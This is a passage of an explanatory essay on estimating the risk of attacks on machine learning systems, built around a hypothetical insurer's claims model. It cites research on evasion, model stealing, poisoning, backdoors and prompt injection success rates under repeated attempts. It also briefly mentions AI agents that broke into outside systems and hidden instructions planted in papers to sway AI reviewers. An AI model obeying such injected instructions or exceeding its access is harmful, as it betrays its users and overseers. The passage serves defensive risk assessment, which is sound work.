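Suppose a ring spends €20,000 on building a copy of the insurer's model and testing edits against it. At an average gain of €115 per attempt, it recovers the money after about 174 attempts. Around 70 of those will succeed, bringing in about €42,000, and around 104 will fail, costing about €21,000. If the ring reaches 1,000 attempts, or 0.5% of the insurer's annual claims, its profit will be €95,000.

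These totals are very sensitive to the success rate. If the rate fell from 40% to 30%, the payoff per attempt would drop to €35 and the ring would need 572 attempts to recover its costs. The figure of 174 also depends on nobody noticing the ring and the rate staying constant. That is unlikely, because an insurer that refused 104 similar claims would probably look into them. Similarly, David C points out that an attacker using prompt injection will probably have to refine his attack, and that his early failures may show up in the logs.

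Fixed costs deter one-time cheats more than professionals. A customer who wants to invent a single dent will not spend €20,000 to do it, but the ring might spend it and sell him the method for €50. He would then get most of the benefit and could expect to recover the price with his first claim. The ring's own costs are also lower because the insurer started from a public model.

Samsinger and colleagues assume that the attacker pays these costs whether or not he goes on to attack, so they don't affect his decision, which depends only on whether one more attempt would be profitable. This is reasonable for a ring that has already built its copy of the model, but wrong for one that is still deciding whether to start. For that ring, the insurer should compare €20,000 with the number of claims it could plausibly file. Samsinger and colleagues list the assumption among those that readers might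 dispute. They also mention their assumption that every success brings the same reward, which is untrue of insurance claims.

Scale also affects risk. A person who tries the fraud once has a 60% chance of losing €205, and an average gain of €115 may not reassure him. Over ten independent attempts, he would still have about a one in six chance of losing money overall. A ring that files hundreds of claims can be much more confident of earning close to the average per claim. So the formula describes organised groups better than nervous individuals, who may avoid a fraud that would pay on average.

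Developers can use the formula to state what a defence is meant to do. The Hacker News described Google's protections for its Gemini models as an attempt to make attacks more difficult, expensive and complex. In the formula, these protections raise the attacker's fixed and running costs and lower the success rate, and an attacker may give up well before that rate reaches zero.

### Attackers who do not fit the calculation

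The formula works best for people who want money, can estimate their chances and act on that estimate. The people who provoked Tay did it for amusement and put no monetary value on that amusement. An economist could still assign it a value in euros, but anyone who can choose the value after seeing the attack can make the formula fit whatever happened.

It is more useful to turn the formula round and ask how much a success would have to be worth. Solving for *R* gives

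smallest worthwhile reward = (*c* + *L*(1 − *p*)) / *p*

For the edited photograph, the attempt is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than (5 + 120) / 0.4, or about €313. The insurer then has to judge whether anyone would value it that highly, for whatever reason. A bored teenager probably would not, but a customer furious about an earlier refusal might. An anonymous user of a public chatbot pays nothing and risks nothing, so the threshold is zero and any motive is enough.

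Attackers may also misjudge their chances. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar assume that attackers can estimate detection rates accurately by trial and error and by consulting other attackers. That may be true of a fraud ring, but a customer trying his first edited photograph has little information from which to estimate his chances. If he believes he has a 40% chance of success when the true figure is 10%, he will attack even though his expected loss is €125. One in ten such people will succeed, and the insurer will have to investigate some of the others. Pushing the success rate below the break-even point therefore makes the fraud unprofitable on average but doesn't eliminate it.

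The defender's ignorance is a bigger difficulty, because every number in the worked example except the insurer's own payments is a guess about other parties. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) examines what happens when such guesses are wrong. In its model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system, and each unit spent on a route makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. The attacker sees how the budget was divided and then chooses a route.

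Suppose an attacker values only one of ten targets that are equally hard to defend. A defender who does not know which one has little choice but to spend a tenth of the budget on each. The attacker then gets ten times the return on his costs that he would have got if the defender had spent the whole budget on the right target. The insurer could be in this position if it spread its effort evenly over edited photographs, false invoices, stolen accounts and seven other frauds that nobody wants to commit.

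Knowing the rewards is not enough, because attackers with the same rewards can have different goals. Barth and colleagues distinguish an attacker who wants the largest profit from one who wants the largest return on each euro he spends. In one example, a defender has nine units to divide between two targets. Against the first kind of attacker, the defender does best to spend all nine on the more valuable target, which leaves the attacker a profit of one unit whichever target he chooses. But attacking the other target then costs nothing, so it offers the second kind of attacker an infinite return. A fraud ring with plenty of capital and few accounts probably cares about profit per claim, while a student with €20 to spend may care more about return. The insurer is unlikely to know which of them it faces.

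Barth and colleagues suggest that the defender learn the attacker's incentives by watching what he attacks. Their method gradually moves budget towards the routes that attackers have used, taking account of all past attacks instead of overreacting to the latest. They prove that the attacker's average profit then approaches what he would have made against the best fixed defence chosen by someone with complete knowledge of the system. Halving the main part of the remaining gap takes about four times as many attacks. The method works even if the attacker is not rational. If an intruder attacks the computers in human resources because he has not realised that the sales database is poorly defended, the defender protects human resources and spends nothing on threats that do not materialise.

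The proof depends on conditions that the insurer meets only in part. One is that no single attack is catastrophic. The insurer can survive a false payment of €900, but if someone stole the whole claims archive, any lesson would come too late to protect it. The defender must also be able to move its budget easily, which the insurer can do by reassigning its investigators. Finally, the defender has to see the attacks. Barth and colleagues had intrusion logs in mind, but a claim that succeeds with an edited photograph looks like any other paid claim. If the insurer studies only the claims it refused, it will learn only about the fraudsters who failed. To learn about the others, it would have to investigate a random sample of paid claims.

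Some attackers want only to make a system work badly. Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, separates adversaries who extract something valuable, those who evade detection on the way to another goal, and those he calls suppressive. A suppressive adversary's payoff is the shortfall he causes:

*u* = *U*<sub>ideal</sub> − *U*<sub>actual</sub>

where *U*<sub>ideal</sub> is the total welfare that others would enjoy if they cooperated and *U*<sub>actual</sub> is what they get. He steals nothing and does not care how the loss is divided. A tracing of payments would never find him, since no money reaches him.

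Hirota shows that someone who would gain from a system's misbehaviour may prefer to wait before causing it. Suppose a dismissed engineer has left a backdoor in an insurer's model and values each euro of damage at one euro. Using the backdoor today would do €100,000 of damage. Next year the insurer plans to let the system settle larger claims, and the damage would be €300,000. Suppose also that trying to keep the backdoor until then would cost him €10,000 and has a 50% chance of success. Waiting is then worth €140,000 to him, so he will not attack yet. A defender who learns only from past attacks would have seen no sign of him and would have spent nothing on stopping him.

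Hirota presents this adversary as an ideal type, not a description of any real person or organisation, and his mathematics concerns two players deciding whether to cooperate, a very different setting from an image classifier. The argument is a reason to include such attackers in a threat model, but it does not show how many there are. Since the insurer cannot estimate the engineer's reward, it can make better use of the other columns in its notes by listing which former employees and suppliers have had access to the model and how much damage each could do with it.

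## What is known about real attackers

So far, the insurer's list of adversaries is based on guesses about who would gain. Many people who could profit from fraud never try it, so the insurer should check which of its suspects resemble attackers in past cases before spending money to stop them.

For each suspect, a reviewer looks for a past attack on a similar system by someone with a similar goal and similar access. The notes should record who attacked, how they did it, whether they got what they wanted and how the victim found out. The insurer's own files are the best place to start. Its investigators know how often customers sent doctored photographs to human assessors, and some of those customers will try the same thing on the model. Public incident databases and threat-intelligence reports, in which security companies describe attacks they have seen, cover many more kinds of system.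 But they don't count the systems that nobody attacked, so a reviewer can't use them to work out what share of systems are attacked.

Published accounts often call an attack "real-world" whether it was carried out by criminals or by researchers with the system owner's permission. A successful attack of either kind shows that the method can work, but a criminal attack also shows that somebody found it worth the trouble.

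### Cheap tricks and calculated ones

Real attackers use simple tactics instead of the powerful algorithms that researchers study, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). A gradient measures how much a slight change to each part of the input would change a model's output, so an attacker who can compute it knows which pixels or bytes to alter. The paper's six authors work at universities and companies including Meta. Their evidence dates from 2022 or earlier, before most companies had put language models into their products.

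Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by inputs altered in this way. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest, they found tricks known for decades.

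The data come from one company and one month, and they include only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A page altered so well that the detector passed it with high confidence would be missing. The sample could still have caught some calculated attacks, because making the smallest change that works tends to leave a page close to the detector's decision threshold, where confidence is low.

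*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which Apruzzese later co-wrote, gives a different account of the same data. It describes the samples as more than 9,000 phishing sites that evaded a commercial detector, and treats them as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial methods. It also accepts that these attackers rely on their knowledge of phishing and may not use the techniques common in image research. The two papers differ largely over what counts as an adversarial method. That distinction makes little difference to the insurer, who faces an altered photo whether the claimant calculated the changes or drew a dent with a photo editor.

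A 2021 contest helps explain why simple methods do well. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Researchers who judge attacks by the number of queries would call the winner's method more efficient, but a criminal might prefer the one that was ready sooner. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences of this kind among 1,549 at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

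Attackers also face whole systems in which the model is one component. Facebook's spam filter has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block bulk attacks, such as repeated queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the outcome depends on several layers and is delayed, a spammer may not learn what gave him away. The insurer could copy part of this by announcing its decisions the next day and giving no score.

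Apruzzese and colleagues allow that some real attackers may compute gradients, but say they cannot yet prove it and call for research on forensic methods. Later papers sometimes make the group's finding sound more current than it is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, which watches a network for break-ins, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than a new search.

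### A case where calculation is the easier route

Attackers are usually said to avoid gradient-based attacks because easier methods work. Malware authors, for example, can disguise a file with standard "packing" tools. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) looked for a deployed system where a gradient-based attack would be the easier option, and found one in Gmail.

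Gmail receives too many attachments to run its most advanced malware scanners on all of them. It first compares each file with signatures of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, a neural network that reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, is one of the programs that identify the type. An attacker who wants to send a malicious PDF only has to make Magika mistake it for another type of file, because Gmail will then send it to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs.

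Google had published Magika, including its parameters. Nasr and colleagues sent several samples through Gmail and confirmed that it was using the published version, which gave them full white-box access to the model. They used gradients to shortlist promising changes to individual bytes, tried a batch of them, kept the best and repeated. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. The researchers also got malware past the entire Gmail system as a proof of concept, but the 90% figure is for Magika alone.

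The researchers then worked with Google's engineers on a defended version of Magika, which Gmail now uses. Even an attacker with large resources has to change 50 bytes to fool it 20% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the number of bytes is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as harmful if it still runs. They aimed to make attacks difficult enough that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system.

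This was a demonstration, done with Gmail's permission, and the researchers sent malware only to themselves. They wrote that real adversaries had very seldom used gradients to harm a production system. The demonstration still weakens the argument that attackers will always have an easier option. The insurer has a similar weak point because it adapted a public model. If it also used a small public model to decide which photographs get a forensic check, a fraud ring might find that model the easiest part of the system to beat.

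### How much access outsiders have

Few companies publish their models as Google did. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked people who build AI systems what outsiders could see and change in those systems for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered at least part of an anonymous 43-question survey, and 201 completed it. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack, including evasion, poisoning and model stealing.

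About a third of the practitioners (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, but gave no access to the training data or the model's parameters. A quarter allowed no access. Only 4.1% reported the combination of access needed for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. The table below compares the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that published attacks needed.

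| Queries | Practitioners whose system allowed this many | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – | – |
| No answer | 19% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on attacks that need a moderate number of queries, although outsiders in practice usually get very few queries or as many as they like. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows an unlimited number, so it would fit about a quarter of the systems in the survey. It would also fit the insurer's system if the insurer offered its payment preview without a limit.

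The assumptions about training data favoured the attacker even more. Of 16 poisoning papers in one review, 13 assumed the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the data, and the other three assumed more. Only 6.6% of practitioners said that outsiders had access to their training data. The fraud ring targeting the insurer would have to file 20,000 claims to control 10% of a year's total. But some researchers have studied poisoning with less than 3% of the data. An attacker could also hide a backdoor in a model that others adapt, and 48.1% of practitioners adapted models made by someone else.

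Practitioners in the survey reported on their own systems and could describe only the routes they knew about, so the real exposure may be greater. Only about 13 of them (4.8%) worked at companies in finance or insurance. The researchers did not give the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about prompt injection. Despite these limits, the survey found that all six attacks were possible against some of the systems, but that most systems did not give outsiders what the published versions require. An insurer should therefore check its own access settings before it borrows a success rate from a research paper.

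### Whether success would have helped the attacker

An attack can fool a model and still be useless to the attacker. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) re-examined eight cases described by others as practical or real-world attacks. Most came from a public list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. The researchers left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as the abuse of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, and added some well-known studies. They asked whether the attacker had an easier way to reach the same end, whether success would have served the attacker's goal, and whether anyone had acted with malice.

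In four of the eight cases, they judged that a real attacker would not have achieved his goal:

- In one study, a printed patch on a hat defeated face recognition. Someone who wants to avoid attention does himself no favours by wearing a strange sticker on his head.
- Researchers copied a commercial translation service by querying it, but only for one pair of languages. Such services cover more than 100 languages, and copying every pair would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times.
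- An attack on a spam filter made by Proofpoint beat one part of the product and left the other parts working.
- A sound that fooled a voice-recognition system seemed to need a room of known size and a fixed distance from the microphone.

In two of the other cases, outsiders reported a weakness or could have exploited one. People studying the antivirus product Cylance found that adding certain strings to malware made the product accept it, and a badly configured server exposed the training data and code of a face-recognition service. Raff and colleagues accept that criminals would have had good reason to exploit either weakness.

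That leaves two cases in which somebody may have acted for gain. In 2011, Google presented evidence that Microsoft's search engine Bing was copying its results, which Microsoft denied. Neither side needed machine learning. The other case is the Chinese tax fraud, in which criminals used software for faking video to animate stolen photographs of faces. Raff and colleagues say that the fraudsters obtained $77 million, but this is close to the value of the false invoices in press reports, so the fraudsters may have kept much less. Of the eight cases, this is still the clearest example of criminals defeating a deployed model for money. Registering users in person would have prevented much of the fraud without any change to the model.

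From such cases, Raff and colleagues argue that most companies do not need a *robust* model, meaning one that its developers have trained to resist altered inputs. Robust models cost more to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of all inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack beats the ordinary model, that the robust model misjudges attacks no more often than other inputs, and that every error costs the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models then do equally well when

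*z* = *A* × *p*

If the ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%, which is less than one percentage point below the ordinary model's.

This result depends heavily on the assumed costs. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, then by the same reasoning the robust model can lose almost nine points before it becomes the worse choice. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude. The calculation also needs a value for *p*, and they chose the values in their risk table by judgement. They recommend that every company have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions, which sets an upper limit on *p*.

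Their advice to most companies does not cover the insurer, because they make exceptions for banks and other financial institutions, governments, and companies whose models others build on. They also expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, its model will eventually become the easiest thing to attack.

Some of Raff and colleagues' reasoning is now dated. They considered model stealing unrealistic because a rival could more easily build its own model, and a copy would never be better than the original. OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek, if true, suggests that a rival may copy a model anyway to save time and money. Their peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, still relies on eight cases, and neither version covers prompt injection.

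### Prompt injection and fraud since 2025

The best-known prompt injections against deployed products in 2025 were demonstrations. They include EchoLeak, the e-mail attack on ChatGPT, and a study in which calendar invitations manipulated Google's Gemini assistants. They show that a stranger could have stolen data from the users of a commercial product, but no criminal is known to have profited from them.

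The hidden instructions that Nikkei found in 17 research papers are better evidence about motive. The people who wrote them wanted good reviews and targeted a process in actual use. The count measures how many papers contained an attempt, but not how many reviews changed as a result. For the insurer, the case is a warning that otherwise respectable people may try an attack that takes one sentence and seems unlikely to be noticed.

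Anthropic reported that a suspected state group had used Claude Code to attack other organisations. Those organisations were the victims, so a developer who counts this as an attack on a deployed language model will overestimate how often outsiders turn a company's own assistant against it. The 2026 incidents in which AI laboratories' own agents broke into outside systems don't belong in the count either, because no adversary was behind them.

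More criminals appear to use AI as a tool than attack it. Jia, writing for the security company ReliaQuest, reports that attackers mostly add AI to methods they already use, which saves them time and makes their phishing pages and messages more convincing. The report draws on the company's incident responses and its research on criminal forums. ReliaQuest sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in describing them as serious, and it gives no figures for attacks on machine learning systems. But its description of familiar methods carried out faster fits what Apruzzese and colleagues saw in 2022. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) also notes that language models can write persuasive text in many languages at minimal cost.

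How much this matters to the insurer depends on which of the attacker's costs falls. In the earlier example, a fraudster paid €5 to edit each photograph and made €115 per attempt on average. If an image generator cuts the €5 to 50 cents, his average gain rises only to €119.50, because penalties for failed claims are his main expense. If more convincing pictures raised his success rate from 40% to 50%, he would gain another €80 per attempt. If AI tools reduced the ring's fixed costs from €20,000 to €2,000, it would recover them after about 18 attempts instead of 174, and much smaller groups could afford to start.

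### Whether few recorded attacks mean low risk

This record may mean that attacks on machine learning are rare and that most companies can spend their money elsewhere. The search of the incident database supports this interpretation because it returned nothing. So do the limits on outsiders' access that Grosse and colleagues found, which they suggest may partly explain why so few incidents are known.

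Attacks may instead be happening without anyone noticing or reporting them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the means to detect and respond to attacks on their machine learning systems. Grosse and colleagues wanted to include the detectability of attacks in their 2023 analysis, but could not use the answers because they were spread so evenly around the middle of a scale from 1 to 100, as one would expect if most respondents did not know.

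Practitioners have also described attacks that are missing from public databases. The 2023 survey cites cases of evasion and poisoning from earlier work, including *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners. Some of these reports may be mistaken, because *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Grosse, Backes and colleagues, 2021) found that practitioners often confused threats to machine learning with unrelated security problems. The same confusion could also lead a company to record a real attack on machine learning as a different kind of security problem.

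A simple product shows how much can go missing:

recorded attacks = attacks × share noticed × share reported

A lack of public reports is not evidence that fraud is rare, or that it is common but hidden. Suppose, using invented figures, that insurers with systems like this one pay 1,000 claims a year on edited photographs, notice 5% of them and publicly report 2% of those they noticed. The public record would then contain one case. It would also contain one case if they paid 20 such claims, noticed half and reported a tenth of those. An insurer cannot tell from the record alone which situation it is in.

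Having few public reports is stronger evidence of low risk for some attacks than for others. Vandals want an audience, so if they regularly caused claims systems to misbehave, people would probably have heard about it. Other attacks are harder to notice, because a claim with a successfully edited photograph looks honest and stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place. For these attacks, few public reports are very weak evidence of low risk.

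The evidence on how attackers work is stronger than the evidence on how often they attack. In the phishing data, the contest and the tax fraud, people with expertise in their field succeeded without computing gradients. The insurer should therefore test for old photographs, borrowed photographs and ordinary editing software before it pays for protection against pixel changes calculated to fool the model. It should still keep those calculated changes on its list, because its base model is public and Nasr and colleagues showed what attackers can do with a public model.

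The table below shows how part of the insurer's list might look after this check.

| Suspect | Nearest evidence | Who did it | What the insurer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant who edits one photograph | Hidden instructions in 17 research papers | People seeking a good review | People whom a system judges will try cheap tricks; the rate is unknown |
| Organised fraud ring | Animated faces in the Chinese tax fraud | Fraudsters, according to prosecutors | Criminals do attack image checks when the reward is large |
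| Ring that calculates changes using a public model | The attack on Gmail's file sorting | Researchers with permission | It can work; criminal use is unconfirmed |
| Competitor that copies the model | OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek | A rival, according to the accuser | The motive is credible; the evidence comes from an interested party |
| Stranger who writes to the planned e-mail assistant | EchoLeak | Researchers | It can work on a commercial product; criminal use is unconfirmed |
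| Worker who mislabels damage | The intern dismissed by ByteDance | An insider, according to the employer | Insiders do sometimes interfere with training |

A threat that has not appeared in a criminal case should stay on the list, with a note of what evidence would change its rating. For the e-mail assistant, that evidence could be the first confirmed theft from a similar product through prompt injection. For edited photographs, it could be the result of the insurer's random check of paid claims.

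## Estimating how likely an attack or a mistake is

The insurer needs to estimate how often each threat on its list will happen. It can calculate the rate of mistakes from its tests, but for attacks it has to judge how hard each one is and how many people will try it, which gives a much less precise estimate.

### Counting honest mistakes

The number of mistakes that matter in a year is

wrong actions = claims × error rate × share of errors that lead to action

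Suppose the model's estimate is wrong by more than a quarter on 2% of photographs (the insurer's figures are again invented). With 200,000 claims a year, that makes 4,000 bad estimates. Suppose also that three-quarters of these differ so much from the amount on the claim form that the rules send them to staff, who correct them. The other 1,000 lead to a wrong payment or refusal.

The last term in the formula depends on people as well as rules. Microsoft warns that users accept wrong outputs when a system's design makes errors hard to spot, and that they may assume there are safeguards when there aren't. If the insurer's staff got used to the model being right and approved a third of the 3,000 bad estimates that reached them, the number of wrong actions would double to 2,000.

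Even a tiny error rate can matter when a system is used heavily. Microsoft points out that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide, though that requires billions of interactions a day. The insurer would see a one-in-a-million mistake about once every five years.

### Why errors are more common in use than in tests

The formula needs the error rate in use, but tests often give a lower one because the test photographs differ from those that customers send. Suppose the model makes a bad estimate on 1% of photographs taken in daylight and 11% of those taken in the dark. If 10% of the test photographs are dark, the test gives an error rate of 2%. If 40% of customers' photographs are dark, the same model has an error rate of 5% in use, and the insurer gets 10,000 bad estimates a year instead of the 4,000 expected from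 the test.

A team can correct for this by measuring the error rate separately in each condition and weighting each rate by how common it expects that condition to be. This works only for conditions the team has thought of and has enough photographs to test.

An average can also hide a group of customers whom the system serves badly. Microsoft notes that AI models perform unevenly across languages, dialects and cultural contexts, particularly where training data are scarce. At the insurer, this group might be owners of rare cars, who file 2% of claims. If the model made bad estimates from a fifth of their photographs, that would add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate, but would affect 800 of these owners a year.

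Developers can also make a test too easy by using it repeatedly. If they train twenty versions of a model and release the one with the best test result, part of that version's lead is probably luck, and it will do slightly worse on new photographs. To avoid this, they can set aside some photographs to use only once, after choosing the version to release.

### What a test without failures proves

Some mistakes are so serious that a team hopes to find none. Suppose the insurer tests 3,000 photographs and never sees the model price bent suspension as a scratch. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

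upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a test this size would come out clean less than one time in twenty. Among 200,000 claims a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 200 cases.

A test without failures therefore has to be very large to be good evidence that a mistake is rare. To support the earlier assumption that the model misjudges one honest claim in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 test photographs without a failure. The upper bound on the error rate is higher for small groups, because fewer of the test photographs show them. A random sample of 3,000 photographs would include about 60 of rare cars. If the model made no mistakes on those 60, the upper bound for rare cars would still be about 5%, or 200 of the 4,000 claims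 that their owners file each year.

The rule also assumes that the team draws its photographs at random from those the system will process in use, and that the model's errors on them are independent. If the 3,000 photographs show 600 cars from five angles each, and the model tends to fail on every picture of a car or on none, the test provides little more information than 600 photographs of different cars would. The bound is then about 0.5%, or 1,000 claims a year.

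### Why random tests do not measure attacks

These bounds do not apply to a fraudster, because he does not choose his photographs at random. An error-free test on ordinary photographs therefore sets no upper limit on his success rate.

Prompt injections can succeed far more often when the attacker can revise them and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in web browsing, includes an experiment with seven agents and 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise them in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 31% to 95%.

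Testing with fixed injections also gave a misleading ranking of the agents. Fixed injections succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, at 0.49%, compared with 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5. Revised attacks, however, succeeded on 65% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 31% against Sonnet 5. Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, revised attacks succeeded 41% of the time when they only had to change its answer, and 8% of the time when they had to change something in an application. If the insurer's planned e-mail assistant can request payments, the 8% figure is more relevant.

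An attacker does not need to know the exact task in advance. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on an agent that used a Claude model from October 2024. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI staff developed new attacks on some tasks and tried them on others. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model is two years old, so the percentages are out of date, but the experiment still shows why a team should not rely on a list of known attacks.

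### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 attempts the chance is about 95%. This matches the rule of three: when the success rate p is small, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

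Attempts are often not independent. The insurer's image model gives the same file the same score, so a fraudster who submits one failed photograph 100 times has in effect made one attempt. Repetition works better against a language model, because its answers to the same prompt vary. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured this on a small open model that was easy to fool. An attacker had a 99.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts if he varied his prompts, and a 93.6% chance if he sent the same prompt each time.

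With larger models, successes tend to be concentrated in a few situations. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, and Anthropic published similar results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions from the average success rate.

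| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five attacks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing (Anthropic) | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 9% |

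In the browsing test, all the successful attacks came from 11 of the 129 scenarios, where about 43% of attempts succeeded. The average across all scenarios, 3.7%, is therefore a poor guide to any particular product. A developer whose product resembles one of the 11 can expect an attacker to succeed within a few attempts, so developers need results by scenario as well as the average.

Anthropic also ran the browsing test with its strongest safeguards switched on, and none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. The ten attempts in each scenario were closely related, so it is safer to apply the rule of three to the 129 scenarios than to the individual attempts. That gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed. The bound holds only for similar scenarios and for attackers no better than the ones in the test.

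The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from failure. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5's initial success rate of 0.49% would lead to success on about 27% of tasks after 64 independent attempts, but the attacker who revised the injections reached 65%. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, more than twice the measured 31%, so the formula gives neither an upper nor a lower limit.

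Attackers also vary widely in how many attempts they need. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a challenge in which teams attacked an e-mail assistant. Teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success when a text classifier guarded the assistant, and 506 when another language model did. If every submission had been equally likely to succeed, the standard deviation would have been about the same as the average. For the text classifier it was almost five times the average, which suggests that some teams succeeded quickly while others took far longer. The averages exclude teams that never succeeded.

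Anthropic acknowledges that its own tests allow more attempts than most real attackers could make without being noticed. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 2% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. His chance of succeeding before he loses the account is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 34%

no matter how patient he is. A ring with many accounts can start again with another one. An attacker may also get many attempts from a single piece of work, because one poisoned web page or document can reach every user whose application retrieves it, as Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, point out.

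To estimate how many successful attacks to expect in a year, the insurer has to multiply the chance that an attacker succeeds by the number of people who will try. Published cases give almost no information about how many people will try.

### Rating the effort an attack needs

Engineers who assess vehicle security often estimate how likely an attack is from the effort it requires, rating attacks that need little effort as more likely. This method, called attack-potential rating, comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of computer products, and the vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434 has adopted it. The vehicle standard also allows ratings based on the attacker's route into the system or on CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities, according to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023).

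An assessor gives an attack points for the time it takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the target, and how limited the attacker's opportunities are. More points mean the attack takes more effort and is less feasible. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists example values from the vehicle standard. An attack that takes up to a day scores 0 for time, up to a month 4, and up to six months 17. Standard equipment scores 0 and specialised equipment 4. A total of up to 13 points counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and higher totals as very low.

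At the insurer, editing a photograph on a phone would score 0. A ring that calculates pixel changes from the public model might need a month (4 points), an expert (6) and specialised equipment (4), and have easy but not unlimited opportunities (1). Its total of 15 points gives medium feasibility. If somebody published a program that did this on a laptop in an afternoon, the total would fall to 1.

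How much an attacker needs to know about the target can greatly change the feasibility rating. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) compares an attack that requires confidential design data with one that does not. Removing that requirement lowered the score from 21 to 8, which raised the feasibility rating from low to high.

Because experts' knowledge changes, the same attack can receive different ratings at different times. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* finds that new knowledge can move the total by up to 16 points, and a different choice of attacker can move it by up to 10. Either change could exceed the width of the medium band. The points also vary between publications. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), for example, gives only 10 points for work of up to six months. An assessor should therefore record the date, the assumed attacker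 and the scale with the rating.

### Fourteen threats to users of Gemini

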